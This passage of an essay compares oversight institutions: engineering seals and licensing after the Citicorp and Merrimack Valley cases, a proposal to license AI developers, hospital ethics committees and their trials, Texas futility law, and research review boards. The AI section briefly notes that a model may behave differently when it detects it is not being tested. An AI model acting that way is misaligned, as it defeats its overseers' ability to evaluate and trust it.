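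Citicorp told the public that the engineers had recommended some extra welding and that there was no danger. Most of New York's newspapers then went on strike, and the full account did not come out for 17 years. Kremer points out in *(Re)examining the Citicorp Case* that officials had secretly planned to evacuate 156 city blocks in a high wind, and that LeMessurier gave a trade magazine a misleading explanation. LeMessurier defended the "white lies" as a way to avoid panic. NSPE's ethics board considered a very similar case in 1998 and disagreed, concluding that engineers could not withhold critical information from thousands of people in danger.

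Kremer also found colleagues who remembered the design differently. One said that LeMessurier had studied quartering winds at the start and decided they didn't matter, and that the two of them had discussed the switch to bolts. A recent book by Michael Greenburg is less flattering than the magazine story. *Author Details Citicorp Tower Design Error and the Race to Fix It*, ENR's review of the book, puts much of the blame on poor communication between the designers and the builders.

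The tower may never have been in the danger that LeMessurier feared. *Wind Effects on a Tall Building with Square Cross-Section*, by Park, Duthinh and colleagues, used modern methods to compare quartering winds, which strike a building's corners, with head-on winds. Duthinh wrote in *Blown Away*, published by the US standards institute NIST, that if the building was safe in head-on winds, it was also safe in quartering winds, whether its joints were bolted or welded. A later paper, Duthinh (2020), found that the combinations of wind loads feared in 1978 are too rare to matter in practice. The original wind-tunnel data are still confidential, so the researchers used data from a tower of similar proportions, and their conclusion depends on the head-on design having been sound. DeCarolis, in *Citicorp Building*, says that he was the student caller, but that he was in his first year of architecture,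 knew nothing about quartering winds and never suggested that the building had a flaw.

LeMessurier was still right to disclose what he believed, since the best information he had suggested a serious risk of mass death. He told his students that an engineer owes society some self-sacrifice in return for a licence. But it is hard to tell how much the licence influenced his decision to disclose. No rule required another review of the building, and he could have kept quiet with little chance of anyone finding out.

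### The Merrimack Valley explosions

On 13 September 2018, high-pressure gas flooded the low-pressure pipes that served homes in three towns north of Boston. The resulting fires and explosions killed one person, sent 22 to hospital and damaged 131 buildings. A crew working for Columbia Gas had just disconnected an old cast-iron main, but the sensors that controlled the pressure regulators were still attached to it. As pressure in the disconnected main fell, the regulators opened fully.

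The crew had followed its instructions, but the plans contained a mistake. *Overpressurization of Natural Gas Distribution System, Explosions, and Fires in Merrimack Valley* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, examines who approved them. The engineer who signed the documents had a degree but not enough experience to sit the final licensing examination. Two licensed engineers had reviewed and approved the project. Neither sealed the plans, because Massachusetts exempted utilities from the requirement. Neither was in "responsible charge", meaning direct control over the engineering decisions.

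The board concluded that someone would probably have caught the missing sensor lines if a licensed engineer had sealed the plans and every relevant department had reviewed them. In November 2018 it urged Massachusetts to end the exemption. The governor signed a law on 31 December requiring a licensed engineer to stamp any gas plans that could pose a material risk to public safety. The board later made recommendations to the 34 states it counted as still having such an exemption. CBS News' *NTSB Recommends Stronger Gas Regulations After Merrimack Valley Explosions* quoted the board's complaint that every state requires a licence to cut hair.

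The case for the seal is weaker than that comparison suggests. Two people with licences had already approved the project, and the engineer who planned it had never looked at the drawings that showed the sensor lines. A third licensed engineer might have missed the lines too. The board blamed the accident on weak engineering management and did not list the missing seal as a cause. Still, an engineer who stakes her licence on a set of plans has a good reason to ask for missing drawings, a stronger one than the two who approved this project had. NSPE, which campaigns against the exemption, concedes that licensing every engineer would not prevent every accident.

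The utility's parent company now requires a seal on complex projects but not on routine ones. It said that sealing every standard design would cause long delays. Its definition of complex includes main replacements with more than two connections to existing pipes, which would have covered the 2018 job, as that had already involved twelve.

### Why software engineers stayed unlicensed

Texas began to license software engineers in June 1998. The ACM's council opposed the idea the next year, and in 2000 it withdrew from a joint project with another computing society because it thought the project had become too focused on licensing.

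The ACM task force objected to both the licensing examinations and licensing itself. The first examination tested subjects such as thermodynamics and fluid mechanics, which programmers rarely need. Examiners used only multiple-choice questions, to avoid legal challenges over marking, and updated the papers about every three years, which was too slow for computing. The other objections would apply even if the examinations were perfect. Experts did not agree on what an engineer has to know to build safety-critical software, and the industrial exemption would cover nearly everyone who wrote it. Licensing would also expose programmers to malpractice suits, so juries and insurers might end up deciding what counted as good practice.

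David Parnas, a computer scientist who supported licensing, replied that software had replaced mechanical and electronic parts in medical devices, factories and aircraft, and that the reasons for licensing other professions now applied to software too. Parnas (2002), in *Licensing Software Engineers in Canada*, also noted that engineers use software to design other critical products, whose safety can depend on that software being correct.

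Some of the task force's objections are weak. It asked which of the many people involved in a large program would need a licence, but by its own description of civil engineering, it would be the person who authorises the design. Legislatures can reverse the exemption, as Massachusetts did for gas. The lack of agreed knowledge is a much stronger objection. A structural engineer can compare the load on a connection with the strength that a building code requires, but in 2002 no comparable calculation existed for a large program.

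Hardly anyone wanted the licence. Four years after Texas introduced it, two sceptical professors wrote in *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing* that it had had "practically no effect" and that no student had asked them about it. NCEES began running a national examination in software engineering in 2013, counted 81 candidates in five sittings, and dropped it after April 2019. IEEE-USA InSight blamed the low numbers partly on the general engineering examination that candidates had to pass first. The exemption is probably a bigger reason, because few employers needed a software engineer with a seal.

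### Quality and cost

Research across licensed occupations gives little support to the claim that licensing improves quality. In a 2015 White House review, only two of twelve studies found that stricter licensing went with better quality, while nine of eleven studies of prices found that it went with higher prices. Those studies covered occupations such as dentistry and teaching, where poor work usually does less harm than a collapsed building, and the harm is easier to measure. Hur, Kleiner and Wang (2014) studied civil, electrical and industrial engineers, but examined the labour market rather than whether licensed engineers build safer things. The evidence on safety therefore consists mostly of accident investigations, which are biased towards failures.

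### Licensing AI developers

In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), the law professor Chinmayi Sharma proposed that AI engineers should need a licence to build commercial products, and that they should develop technical standards and police their own profession. A narrower rule would not require developers to have a licence, but would require a named person to sign off on a model before a company releases it.

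That person could confirm that the company ran every test it had promised, that it tested the version it is about to release, and that someone resolved the problems the tests revealed. These checks are clerical, but they matter. The Hyatt walkways fell because nobody recalculated the loads after a late design change. The equivalent in AI would be releasing a model that the company had trained further after its safety tests, without repeating them.

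An engineer asked to sign off on an AI model could not calculate whether it is safe. Tests cover only a sample of its behaviour, and it may behave differently with users or when it detects that nobody is testing it. The ACM's objection about agreed knowledge applies at least as strongly here as it did to ordinary software. If she signed honestly, she would be certifying that the company had followed a procedure and that she knew of no reason to stop, which is much less than a structural engineer certifies about a beam.

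Even that could be useful if the signer was in responsible charge and not just the last person to sign a form. The Hyatt ruling made an engineer answerable for work that other people had done under his seal, and anyone facing that liability would want to see the results and talk to the people who ran the tests. But careful people might refuse the job, and the company might fill it with someone less careful. A licence that a board could revoke would help, provided the board had a standard to judge the signer by. The law would also have to leave out the industrial exemption, since almost everyone who builds these models is a company employee.

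## Hospital ethics committees

Hospital ethics committees advise doctors, patients and families on difficult decisions, often about whether to keep a dying patient on life support. Most can't block a decision, whereas a licensed engineer can stop a design by withholding her seal. Researchers have tested the committees' advice in randomised trials with patients, so there is better evidence on whether it changes decisions than there is for codes or licences.

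### How hospitals came to have committees

The first famous committee had the power to decide which patients received kidney dialysis. In 1960 Belding Scribner, a Seattle doctor, developed a tube that could stay in a patient's arm, which made long-term dialysis possible. A dialysis centre opened in the city in 1962, but it had far fewer places than there were patients who would die without treatment. Doctors screened out the medically unsuitable, and an anonymous committee of seven, most of them not doctors, chose among the rest. Life magazine reported that year that the members considered things like income, marital status, education and occupation. Critics objected that the members favoured people like themselves. In 1972 Congress extended Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, to almost everyone with kidney failure, and the need to choose largely disappeared.

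Today's hospital ethics committees owe more to a court case, *In Re Quinlan*. Karen Ann Quinlan, 22, lay unconscious on a respirator in a New Jersey hospital, and her father wanted it removed. Her doctors argued that the decision belonged to medical experts, and Religion Unplugged's *50 Years After Quinlan* recounts that the trial court sided with them in November 1975. The state's Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling the following March. According to Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, the court refused to let any one doctor's professional judgement settle the matter.

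The Center for Practical Bioethics' *Case Study* reproduces the court's conditions for removing Quinlan's respirator. Her guardian and family had to agree, and her doctors had to conclude that she had no reasonable possibility of regaining consciousness. The doctors then had to consult a hospital ethics committee. If the committee agreed with their prognosis, they could withdraw life support, and nobody involved would face civil or criminal liability.

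This was a narrow job for an ethics committee, since whether a patient can recover is a medical question. New Jersey's later guidelines called such bodies "prognosis committees". But the judgment gave hospitals a reason to want a committee, because the committee's agreement offered legal protection. *Reconciling Quinlan and Saikewicz* compares the judgment with a 1977 Massachusetts ruling, in which the judges insisted that courts, rather than committees, should make the final decision.

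Hospitals were slow to follow New Jersey. Only 1% of US hospitals had an ethics committee in 1983, when the first national conference on the committees met, according to *Health Care Ethics Consultation in the United States* (2016), the introduction to a journal issue on the subject. That year a presidential commission on medical ethics urged hospitals to review decisions about patients who could not decide for themselves. It suggested committees as one way to do this, and wanted researchers to evaluate them because there was little experience with them.

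Disputes over disabled newborns put more pressure on hospitals. In April 1982 a baby with Down's syndrome and a blocked oesophagus died in Bloomington, Indiana, after the parents refused surgery and the state courts declined to intervene. The Reagan administration warned hospitals that they could lose federal money for withholding treatment from disabled infants. In 1983 it told them to post a hotline number for reporting such cases, and it sent investigators to some hospitals at short notice. The American Academy of Pediatrics opposed the hotline and proposed review committees instead. In 1984 the government's revised rule encouraged hospitals to form these committees. The US Supreme Court struck down the rule's mandatory parts in 1986, but by then many hospitals had formed one.

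In 1992 the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of American hospitals, began requiring them to have some way of addressing ethical concerns. Hospitals take its rules seriously because accreditation helps them qualify for Medicare payments. American Medical News (2008) credits this requirement with firmly establishing the committees' role, and reports that by 1999–2000, 95% of general hospitals offered ethics consultation or were setting it up.

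The New Jersey court took the idea of an ethics committee from an article by a paediatrician, Karen Teel, and the paediatricians' academy promoted committees, though partly to keep federal investigators away. But committees became common only after courts, the government and an accreditor gave hospitals reasons to have one. Meyer and Rowan's theory of decoupling would predict that some committees formed for these reasons do very little.

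### A consultation from start to finish

A hypothetical patient, aged 74, has spent three weeks on a ventilator after a severe stroke. He can't communicate and left no written instructions. His doctor thinks further treatment is hopeless. His daughter wants every possible treatment, while his son says his father would have hated to live like this. A nurse who has looked after him since he arrived calls the hospital's ethics service.

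A nurse in a U.S. hospital with an active ethics consultation service can almost certainly request a consultation. *Ethics Consultation in U.S. Hospitals* (Fox, Danis and colleagues, 2021), a national survey, found that every hospital with an active service let anyone involved in a case ask for one, and only 2.4% of services required the attending physician's permission first. This access matters because senior doctors don't report every dispute. In *To evaluate the effectiveness of health care ethics consultation*, Chen, Chu and colleagues (2014) found that nurses in three intensive care units in Taiwan made 37 of 62 requests, including 13 of the 16 that involved disagreement among the staff.

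In the US, a team of about four people usually takes the case. Doctors and nurses make up almost half of the people who do this work, and most of the others are social workers, chaplains, administrators or other health workers. Only 8% have completed a fellowship or graduate degree in bioethics, and about 41% learned the work without direct supervision from an experienced colleague.

*A Process and Format for Clinical Ethics Consultation* says a consultant should gather and analyse all the relevant information before recommending anything. Fox and colleagues asked consultation services how they do this. Over 90% often or always read the patient's record and talk individually with the clinical staff, and 70% often or always talk individually with the patient or family. Group meetings with staff are also more common than group meetings with relatives. More hospitals require someone to notify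 the attending doctor of a consultation (55%) than require someone to notify the patient or the patient's representative (25%).

Suppose the team does meet her and learns that she expects her father to suffocate in pain if the ventilator stops. The doctor explains how drugs would prevent this. The son and daughter still disagree, so the team suggests continuing treatment for another week and stopping if the man shows no sign of awareness. The team could instead have set out several acceptable options and left the choice to the family and the doctor. On average, services recommend a single best course in 46% of cases, recommend a range of options in 50%, and make no recommendation in 4%.

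In about 81% of cases, the team then writes a note in the patient's record, although some of these notes are very brief. In 14% of hospitals, the service never puts anything in the record, so a doctor who takes over the case might not know that a consultation took place.

The doctor and whoever legally speaks for the patient still make the decision. A doctor who rejects the team's advice should explain why, and the note in the record makes the explanation harder to avoid.

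### How often hospitals use them

Ellen Fox, a physician and ethics consultant, led two national surveys of ethics consultation. Each used a random sample of 600 general hospitals. The researchers oversampled large hospitals because they expected them to do most of the consulting, then weighted the results to represent the whole country. In each hospital, they looked for the "best informant", the person most involved in ethics consultation.

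The first survey, from 1999 and 2000, had a response rate of 87.4%. It found that 81% of general hospitals had an ethics consultation service, but the median service had handled only three cases in the previous year. Fox (2016) recalls in *Strategies to Improve Health Care Ethics Consultation* that bioethicists saw the findings as a "wake-up call". They responded with standards of competence, a code of ethics for consultants and plans for certification.

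Fox and colleagues collected the data for the follow-up between March 2017 and September 2018, and 77.1% of the sampled hospitals responded. They estimated that the number of ethics consultations had nearly doubled, from 35,000 to 68,000 a year. But US hospitals admit roughly 35 million patients a year, so even the higher figure is about one consultation for every 500 admissions.

The median was still three. Almost all the growth was in hospitals with at least 400 beds, where the median more than doubled. In hospitals with fewer than 100 beds, which make up half the total, the median was one, and 27% of those with a service had handled no cases in the past year. Fox told the Greenwall Foundation, which funded the follow-up, that large and small hospitals were "two completely different worlds".

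The share of hospitals that formally evaluated their ethics service fell from 28.0% to 19.1%, despite two decades of efforts by the profession to raise its standards. Formal evaluation only required collecting and analysing data on consultations. Among the hospitals that described their process, a quarter relied entirely on members of the service discussing their own past cases, and 14% mentioned a review by an outside ethics expert.

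Both surveys relied on one person's account of each hospital. This is less of a problem for the low case numbers, since a respondent trying to make the committee look active would not report only one case a year.

The low numbers are harder to interpret, because the surveys don't show whether a hospital has few ethical conflicts or whether nobody calls the committee about them. A small rural hospital may transfer its most difficult patients or settle most disagreements informally. The doctors and ethicists interviewed by American Medical News thought that hospitals underused their services and that this led to higher costs and ugly disputes.

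### The 2003 trial

Lawrence Schneiderman and colleagues conducted the largest randomised trial of ethics consultation, in seven US intensive care units. *Benefits of Ethics Consultation When Life-Sustaining Treatments are Unlikely to be Beneficial* (2003), a summary with a commentary by the physician Uday Nanavaty, describes the trial in detail. Nurses looked for adult patients whose care had caused, or was about to cause, a conflict over values. For instance, staff might disagree about whether to continue aggressive treatment, or relatives about who should speak for the patient.

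The researchers enrolled 551 patients. A computer assigned 278 to be offered a consultation and 273 to usual care. In the first group, the consultant asked the treating doctor for permission, identified the ethical problem and presented options to the people involved. The consultant also wrote a note in the patient's chart and offered a follow-up meeting. Staff could still request a consultation for patients in the usual-care group.

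The main results cover only patients who died in hospital:

| Average days among patients who died | Offered consultation | Usual care |
|---|---:|---:|
| In hospital | 8.66 | 11.62 |
| In intensive care | 6.42 | 7.86 |
| On a ventilator | 6.52 | 8.22 |
| Receiving artificial nutrition or hydration | 7.36 | 8.38 |

The first three differences were statistically significant, and the fourth was not. In interviews, 87% of the doctors, nurses, patients and family representatives agreed the consultations had been helpful. They also said they had not felt coerced.

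This is good evidence that advice can change decisions. The doctors could refuse the consultation or ignore the consultant's advice, yet patients in the group offered one still spent less time on machines before they died. Only 211 of the 278 patients the computer assigned to the consultation group received a consultation, while 77 of the 273 assigned to usual care also received one. Nanavaty thought this made the cause of the results harder to identify. But such mixing usually makes two groups look more alike, so it is unlikely to have created the difference by itself.

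A bigger problem is that the results include only patients who died, and the consultations may have affected who died. Suppose a consultation led a family to stop treatment early for a patient who would otherwise have left hospital alive. That patient's short stay would then be included in the results and lower the consultation group's average stay, even if the consultations shortened no one else's treatment.

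In the consultation group, 63% of patients died, compared with 58% in the usual-care group. The difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that consultation did not affect mortality. That conclusion is too strong, because with this many patients the results are compatible with anything from about 3 percentage points fewer deaths to 13 points more. Nanavaty also pointed out that a larger trial might have found a real increase, which would support the fear that consultation is a pretext for "pulling the plug".

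More deaths would not necessarily mean that the consultations did harm, since some patients would rather die sooner than spend another month on a ventilator. But the trial did not measure whether the decisions matched what patients wanted, which is probably the most important thing to know about an ethics consultation. It counted treatment as nonbeneficial if the patient died before leaving hospital, which nobody at the bedside could have known in advance. A family might also value treatment that gave the patient three more days if a relative was travelling to say goodbye.

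### Later trials and reviews

Schneiderman also worked on a later trial, which had a very different result. *Seeking to Reduce Nonbeneficial Treatment in the ICU* (Andereck, McGaughey and colleagues, 2013) reports on 384 patients who had spent at least five days in intensive care at a San Francisco hospital. A trained bioethicist joined the care of every patient in one group, whether or not anyone had noticed a conflict. This made no detectable difference to time in hospital, use of life support, cost or satisfaction. In both groups, patients who died had spent an average of 11 days in intensive care.

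The most likely explanation is that ethics consultants help mainly when there is already a dispute to resolve. Most long stays in intensive care don't involve one, so the bioethicist may have had little to change. But the trial could have missed a modest effect, because it took place in one hospital and only 108 of its patients died.

Chen and colleagues randomised the 62 requests they received in Taiwan to consultation or usual care. Staff and families reached a consensus on the goal of care for 28 of the 33 patients in the consultation group, compared with 7 of the 29 in the usual-care group. These figures may overstate the effect because the two groups had different tests for consensus. The family and staff had to agree in the usual-care group, but in the consultation group it was enough that someone followed one of the consultant's suggested options.

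Much of the difference in length of stay that the study found seems to date from before anyone asked for a consultation, so consultation can't have caused that part. The median hospital stay was 25 days with consultation and 70 without, a gap of 45 days, but the gap was only 14 days counting from when the conflict arose. Medians don't subtract exactly, so this comparison is approximate. The 14-day gap is more relevant, but it comes from very few patients, and the staff knew which of them had a consultant.

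In all three trials, a slightly higher share of patients died in the group assigned to an ethicist. An earlier pilot trial found no difference. Across the four trials, 53% of patients in the consultation groups died, compared with 46% in the usual-care groups, a difference just short of statistical significance. These results don't justify telling families that consultation has no effect on survival.

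Reviewers disagree about how much the research has established. A 2019 review by Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, examined studies comparing formal involvement by ethicists or ethics committees with other care. It found too little evidence to judge the effect of that involvement, according to Evidence Aid's *Insufficient evidence to know whether formal ethical involvement in case management* (2020). *Non-Pharmacological Interventions for Minimizing Physical Restraints Use in Intensive Care Units*, a broader review of intensive care research, reported moderate to high-quality evidence that ethics consultation shortens intensive care by 1.21 days on average, with no effect on mortality.

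Researchers haven't agreed on what ethics consultation is supposed to achieve. *Clinical ethics consultations* (Bell, Salis and colleagues, 2022) examined 48 studies, which measured very different outcomes, few of them with validated tools. It also noted that patients and clinicians may want different things from a consultation. An intensive care doctor may consider fewer days of treatment before a patient's death a good outcome, while the patient's family may not.

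### Texas: when the committee decides

Texas passed a law in 1999 that gives hospital committees much more power. It applies when a doctor considers life-sustaining treatment inappropriate but the patient, or the person who speaks for the patient, wants it to continue. Under the original Texas Advance Directives Act, the process worked like this:

1. The doctor refers the disagreement to the hospital's ethics or medical committee, and cannot sit on the committee for that case.
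2. The hospital gives the family at least 48 hours' notice of the meeting, which they may attend.
3. The committee gives the family a written explanation of its decision.
4. If the committee agrees with the doctor, the hospital continues treatment for ten days while it helps to look for another hospital willing to take the patient.
5. If nobody accepts the patient, the doctor may withdraw life support over the family's objection.

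Doctors and hospitals that follow this process are protected from lawsuits, prosecution and professional discipline. A judge can extend the ten days only if another hospital can reasonably be expected to take the patient. The family cannot appeal to a court over whether the treatment is inappropriate.

The New Jersey court also tied legal protection to a committee's agreement, but it did so to let a family stop treatment against the doctors' wishes, while the Texas law lets doctors stop treatment against the family's. Supporters of the Texas law argue that doctors should not have to inflict painful treatment that they believe can't help, and that a written procedure is fairer than leaving each hospital to improvise. Without one, a doctor might give in to whichever family threatened to sue.

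Opponents' main objection is about due process, the legal principle that the state must use fair procedures before taking away someone's life, liberty or property. The hospital chooses the committee, and many members may work with the doctor whose judgement they are reviewing. The law did not define "inappropriate" treatment, so a family could not know what they had to disprove. Two days is very little time to find a lawyer or an independent medical opinion while a relative is in intensive care.

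A Texas appeals court took these objections seriously in the case of Tinslee Lewis, a baby with severe heart and lung disease. In 2019 a committee at Cook Children's Medical Center in Fort Worth agreed with her doctors that they should withdraw life support. Her mother sued. In 2020 the court ordered the hospital to continue treatment during the case, and found that the mother could probably show that the process violated her daughter's right to due process. Tinslee went home in 2022. She would almost certainly have died if the doctors had withdrawn treatment in 2019, though her survival does not prove that they were wrong about her suffering or her long-term prospects.

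The legislature amended the law in 2023. Families now get seven days' notice of the meeting instead of 48 hours, and the hospital must continue treatment for 25 days instead of ten. The process no longer applies to patients who can make their own decisions. The amendment also limits how committees may consider a patient's disability and requires hospitals to report their use of the process to the state. These changes give families a better chance to respond and find another hospital, but the objection about independence remains because the hospital still appoints the people who decide.

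A hospital can do more about this than Texas law requires. Boston Children's Hospital reasons in its policy on futile treatment that futility is almost never purely a medical question, so it wants a substantial share of the committee to come from outside medicine and nursing, including former patients or their relatives. These members are less likely to defer to a doctor they see every week, although the hospital still chooses them.

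### Whose interests a committee serves

Critics say ethics committees serve the hospital even where they only advise. In 1991 the lawyer George Annas warned that they might move from offering ethical comfort to providing ethical cover. The surveys give some support to this suspicion. Most people who carry out consultations work in health care or hospital administration, and only about 4% are lay people. Consultants are also more likely to speak with staff than with patients or relatives. Even a committee acting in good faith may accept the hospital's account of a case if its members hear that account first and most often.

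Committees don't always side with the clinicians, though. *Ethical Framework to Guide Decisions of Treatment Over Objection* (2023) reviewed consultations at a New York medical centre about patients who refused treatment but lacked the capacity to decide. The consultants recommended treating the patient anyway in 63% of cases, but not in the rest. In *High-Intensity End-of-Life Care Remains the Default at Hospitals*, clinicians complained that ethics committees sometimes undermined their attempts to scale back treatment they considered nonbeneficial.

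Defenders of advisory committees argue that doctors listen because the committee doesn't threaten them. A doctor who can reject the advice has less reason to hide a difficult case, bring a lawyer or argue over every sentence in the note. The 2003 trial fits this argument, since the consultants needed the treating doctor's permission and about three-quarters of the patients in the consultation group received a consultation. But no trial has compared advisory committees with binding ones, so nobody knows whether doctors would have cooperated less if the consultants could have overruled them.

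An advisory committee is best suited to cases where the doctor wants help, or at least doesn't mind it. It is much less useful when the doctor is the problem, or when the hospital wants to discharge a patient to save money, because the people with the most to lose from its advice are free to reject it. Posing no threat to doctors is also probably not enough to make them use a committee, since the typical hospital consults its own only three times a year.

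## Research review boards that can withhold approval or money

A doctor can ignore a hospital ethics committee's advice about how to treat a patient, but she usually needs approval from an institutional review board (IRB) before running an experiment on the same patient. A hospital that lets her proceed without that approval can lose its federal research money.

### How approval became compulsory

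In 1932 the US Public Health Service began a study of untreated syphilis in about 600 Black men around Tuskegee, Alabama, roughly 400 of whom had the disease. Its doctors lied to the men about what the study was for, and kept penicillin from them after it became the standard treatment in the 1940s. In 1969 a panel of doctors advised the government to continue the study. It ended in 1972, after a former employee of the service took the story to the press.

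In 1974 Congress passed the National Research Act, which required universities and hospitals that wanted federal health grants for research on people to have a board review the research. The Public Health Service had required something similar since 1966, but only as agency policy. The Act also created a commission, whose Belmont Report of 1979 set out the principles that boards still use: respect for persons, beneficence (doing good and avoiding harm) and justice.

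The requirement then spread. In 1981 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applied it to trials of the products it regulates, including company-funded trials. In 1991, according to the think tank IFP, 15 federal agencies adopted shared regulations known as the Common Rule.

### From application to decision

Suppose the insulin pump company wants to test its overnight updates on 60 volunteers. The FDA regulates pumps, so the company needs a board's approval even though it takes no federal money. The lead researcher sends the board the protocol (the detailed study plan), the consent form, and anything else the volunteers will see. Some harmless studies are exempt, and others get a quick review by one or two members, but a trial that could interrupt someone's insulin goes to the full board.

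*Human Subjects Research*, a GAO investigator's testimony to Congress (Kutz, 2009), summarises the rules for a review board meeting. The board needs at least five members, including a scientist and a non-scientist, and none can have a stake in the project. Members must find that the researchers have minimised the risks, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the likely benefits, and that the plans for consent and privacy are adequate.

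The board might ask for an alarm that wakes the volunteer if the pump stops, and for a sentence in the consent form about the two test pumps that stalled. The trial can't start until the researcher makes the changes and the board approves the study. If she later wants to send the updates at midnight instead of 3 a.m., she has to submit an amendment and wait for approval again. The board also has to review a risky study at least once a year while it runs.

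### What boards change

Boards reject few studies but require changes to many. *Ethical standards for medical research in the Israeli military* reports that a military board rejected 19 proposals and approved 302 between 2013 and 2015. It required changes to 134 of the approved protocols (44%). About a third of the changes were extra precautions for soldiers who volunteer. *Is Your Ethics Committee Efficient?* reports that a Thai university's committee refused 2% of clinical studies, deferred 13% and approved the other 85% with requests for revision.

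Many of the changes concern the consent form. Lidz, Appelbaum and colleagues (2012), in *How closely do institutional review boards follow the common rule?*, examined reviews of 104 protocols and found that boards questioned or asked for changes to informed consent in 92 of them (88%). Boards were less thorough about risk. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science*, a critique of the system that draws on the same data, notes that half of the reviews did not compare risks with benefits. Among studies with more than minimal risk, 21% of reviews did not cover ways to reduce it. The regulations make both risk reduction and the comparison with benefits conditions of approval, though members may have considered them without discussing them or found the written application convincing.

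*Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations* followed two studies that went to 35 boards in total. Fifteen boards asked for changes to the consent documents, and only four asked for changes to the protocol. Of the 65 changes to consent documents, 23 concerned readability, grammar or wording. The boards at the coordinating hospitals reviewed the studies first and requested the most changes, so later boards may have had less left to fix.

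Better wording in a consent form can matter a great deal to a volunteer who would have refused if she had understood the risk, but it doesn't make the study safer for those who still agree to take part.

Some boards do examine a study's design, which matters because a badly designed trial exposes people to risk without producing reliable knowledge. The Thai committee commented on the methods of more than 90% of clinical studies. But many boards get little help with judging design. In *Flying Blind*, Shum, Hey and colleagues (2024) searched the guidance that 35 American institutions give their boards and applicants for terms related to scientific quality. Only 53% mentioned ways to reduce bias, such as not telling patients which treatment they are getting, and only 10% mentioned controlling for confounders (other differences between groups that could explain a result).

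Boards also disagree about identical studies. For *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial* (2016), Gale, Hyde and Modi sent the same application to 12 British committees, whose members didn't know they were part of an experiment. The proposed trial would compare two common practices, stopping or continuing milk feeds when a premature baby needs a blood transfusion. Babies would take part unless their parents opted out.

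Eleven committees asked for changes to the documents. Nine questioned the opt-out, and the researchers defended it each time. In the end, nine committees approved the trial and three rejected it because they did not consider the opt-out valid consent. A British trial in several hospitals needs approval from only one committee, so whether this trial was approved would have depended on which committee reviewed it.

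Review boards sometimes agree. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* describes an improvement study in which all 14 hospitals got approval for a standard protocol without revisions. Boards probably agree more often when a study raises no difficult questions, and Gale and colleagues had deliberately included several in theirs.

### The Johns Hopkins suspension

In May 2001 Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old laboratory technician, took part in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University. She inhaled hexamethonium, a drug doctors had once given intravenously for high blood pressure, so that researchers could see how her lungs responded. The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2002) reported that she was in intensive care five days later and died on 2 June.

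The university's board had approved the study. *Hospital halts research after volunteer's death* reports that an internal committee found that other researchers had used inhaled hexamethonium without incident, but that the board should have asked the lead researcher to get the FDA's opinion. The consent form also omitted information about the study's main danger. CBS News quoted a federal letter complaining that the form did not tell volunteers that the inhaled drug was experimental and lacked FDA approval.

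On 19 July OHRP, the federal office that oversees the boards, suspended nearly all federally funded research on people at Johns Hopkins University. PBS's *Research Halt* reported that the suspension covered 2,400 experiments with 15,000 participants and $300 million in federal funding. The office exempted studies that were in the participants' interests, such as trials for patients with fatal diseases. The university called the decision "unwarranted" and said it could be devastating for trials under way, according to News On 6's *JOHNS HOPKINS' studies involving human subjects suspended following healthy volunteer's death* (2001). Three days after the suspension, the office reinstated most of the studies.

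The suspension was short, but it gave every research university a strong reason to take its board seriously, because the federal office could cut off the money. The board could have stopped Roche's study before it began, but it didn't see a reason to.

### The fictitious trial

Eight years later, GAO investigators showed how easy it could be to get a board's approval. Kutz told Congress that they had invented a medical device company, a researcher with a forged medical licence, and a device to help women heal after surgery. The device matched several of the FDA's published examples of "significant risk" devices. The investigators sent a deliberately vague protocol to three commercial boards that seemed to require the least initial paperwork.

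Two of the boards asked such detailed questions that the investigators gave up. A member of one later called the proposal the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The third board decided it was "probably very safe" and approved it unanimously after minor edits. The investigators had told the third board the FDA had already cleared the device for sale, and nobody there checked the FDA's public database.

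The investigators also set up a fake board, which had a mailbox instead of an office and advertised "Fast Approval!" The health department registered it online. A real company then sent the fake board its plans to add a clinic to a trial involving invasive surgery. Health officials told the investigators that the department did not check whether registration information was true.

Coast IRB of Colorado approved the fictitious device. According to ProPublica's *Reports show weaknesses in oversight of clinical trials*, the board admitted that it had relied on its members' professional credentials to protect the system. CenterWatch's *Coast IRB to Close in Wake of GAO Investigation* reports that the FDA sent the board a warning letter listing five serious violations, and that the board soon closed.

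We can't tell from three boards, chosen for their light paperwork, how many others would have approved the device. But a dishonest company needs only one approval, just as the employer in Davis's argument can keep asking engineers until one agrees. Commercial boards also earn their fees from the companies whose studies they review, so a board that asks hard questions may lose customers to one that doesn't.

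### Whom the boards protect

Critics say that boards mainly protect institutions from scandal and regulators. The evidence on consent forms fits this view. An inspector can easily check whether a form contains the required paragraphs, but can't easily tell whether a board weighed the risks sensibly. After the Johns Hopkins suspension, a university would have good reason to concentrate on what an inspector is likely to check.

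Critics also complain that boards burden harmless research. The American Association of University Professors concluded in its report *Institutional Review Boards and Social Science Research* that boards too often apply the standards of medical experiments to social science. A sociologist who interviews shop assistants about their working hours is unlikely to injure anyone, but may have to wait for permission to start.

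*Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards*, a review of earlier studies, concluded that boards delay research and sometimes demand contradictory changes, but found too little evidence to estimate the overall burden. In the British experiment, committees took a median of 14 working days after their meeting to reach a final decision, which doesn't seem excessive for a trial on premature babies.

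*Institutional Review Board Assessment* gives several arguments in defence of review boards. Researchers can't ethically expose people to unreviewed experiments just to measure how many more would be harmed. A comparison that removed only one board would understate the system's effect, because scientists would still be working in a system that expects review. Few proposals today are obviously unethical, and boards do most of their good by improving acceptable ones. Some disagreement is also normal when small groups judge hard questions.

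This is a good reply to the claim that boards achieve nothing, but a less convincing defence of how they spend their time, because a board doesn't need a controlled trial to learn that it should compare risks with benefits. Christine Grady, a bioethicist at the National Institutes of Health, looked for better evidence and found 45 studies of review boards, none of which had tried to measure the boards' effectiveness, according to CenterWatch's *NIH official sees need to evaluate effectiveness of IRBs*. So nobody can say with much confidence whether the protection is worth the delay.

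### Facebook's experiment on emotions

In a 2012 experiment, Facebook showed 689,003 users fewer positive or fewer negative posts in their News Feeds without telling them. Users who saw a more negative feed then wrote slightly more negative posts. The results caused a public outcry when a scientific journal published them in 2014. *Everything we know about Facebook's secret mood manipulation experiment* reported that one of the researchers wrote that the paper's benefits might not have justified "all of this anxiety".

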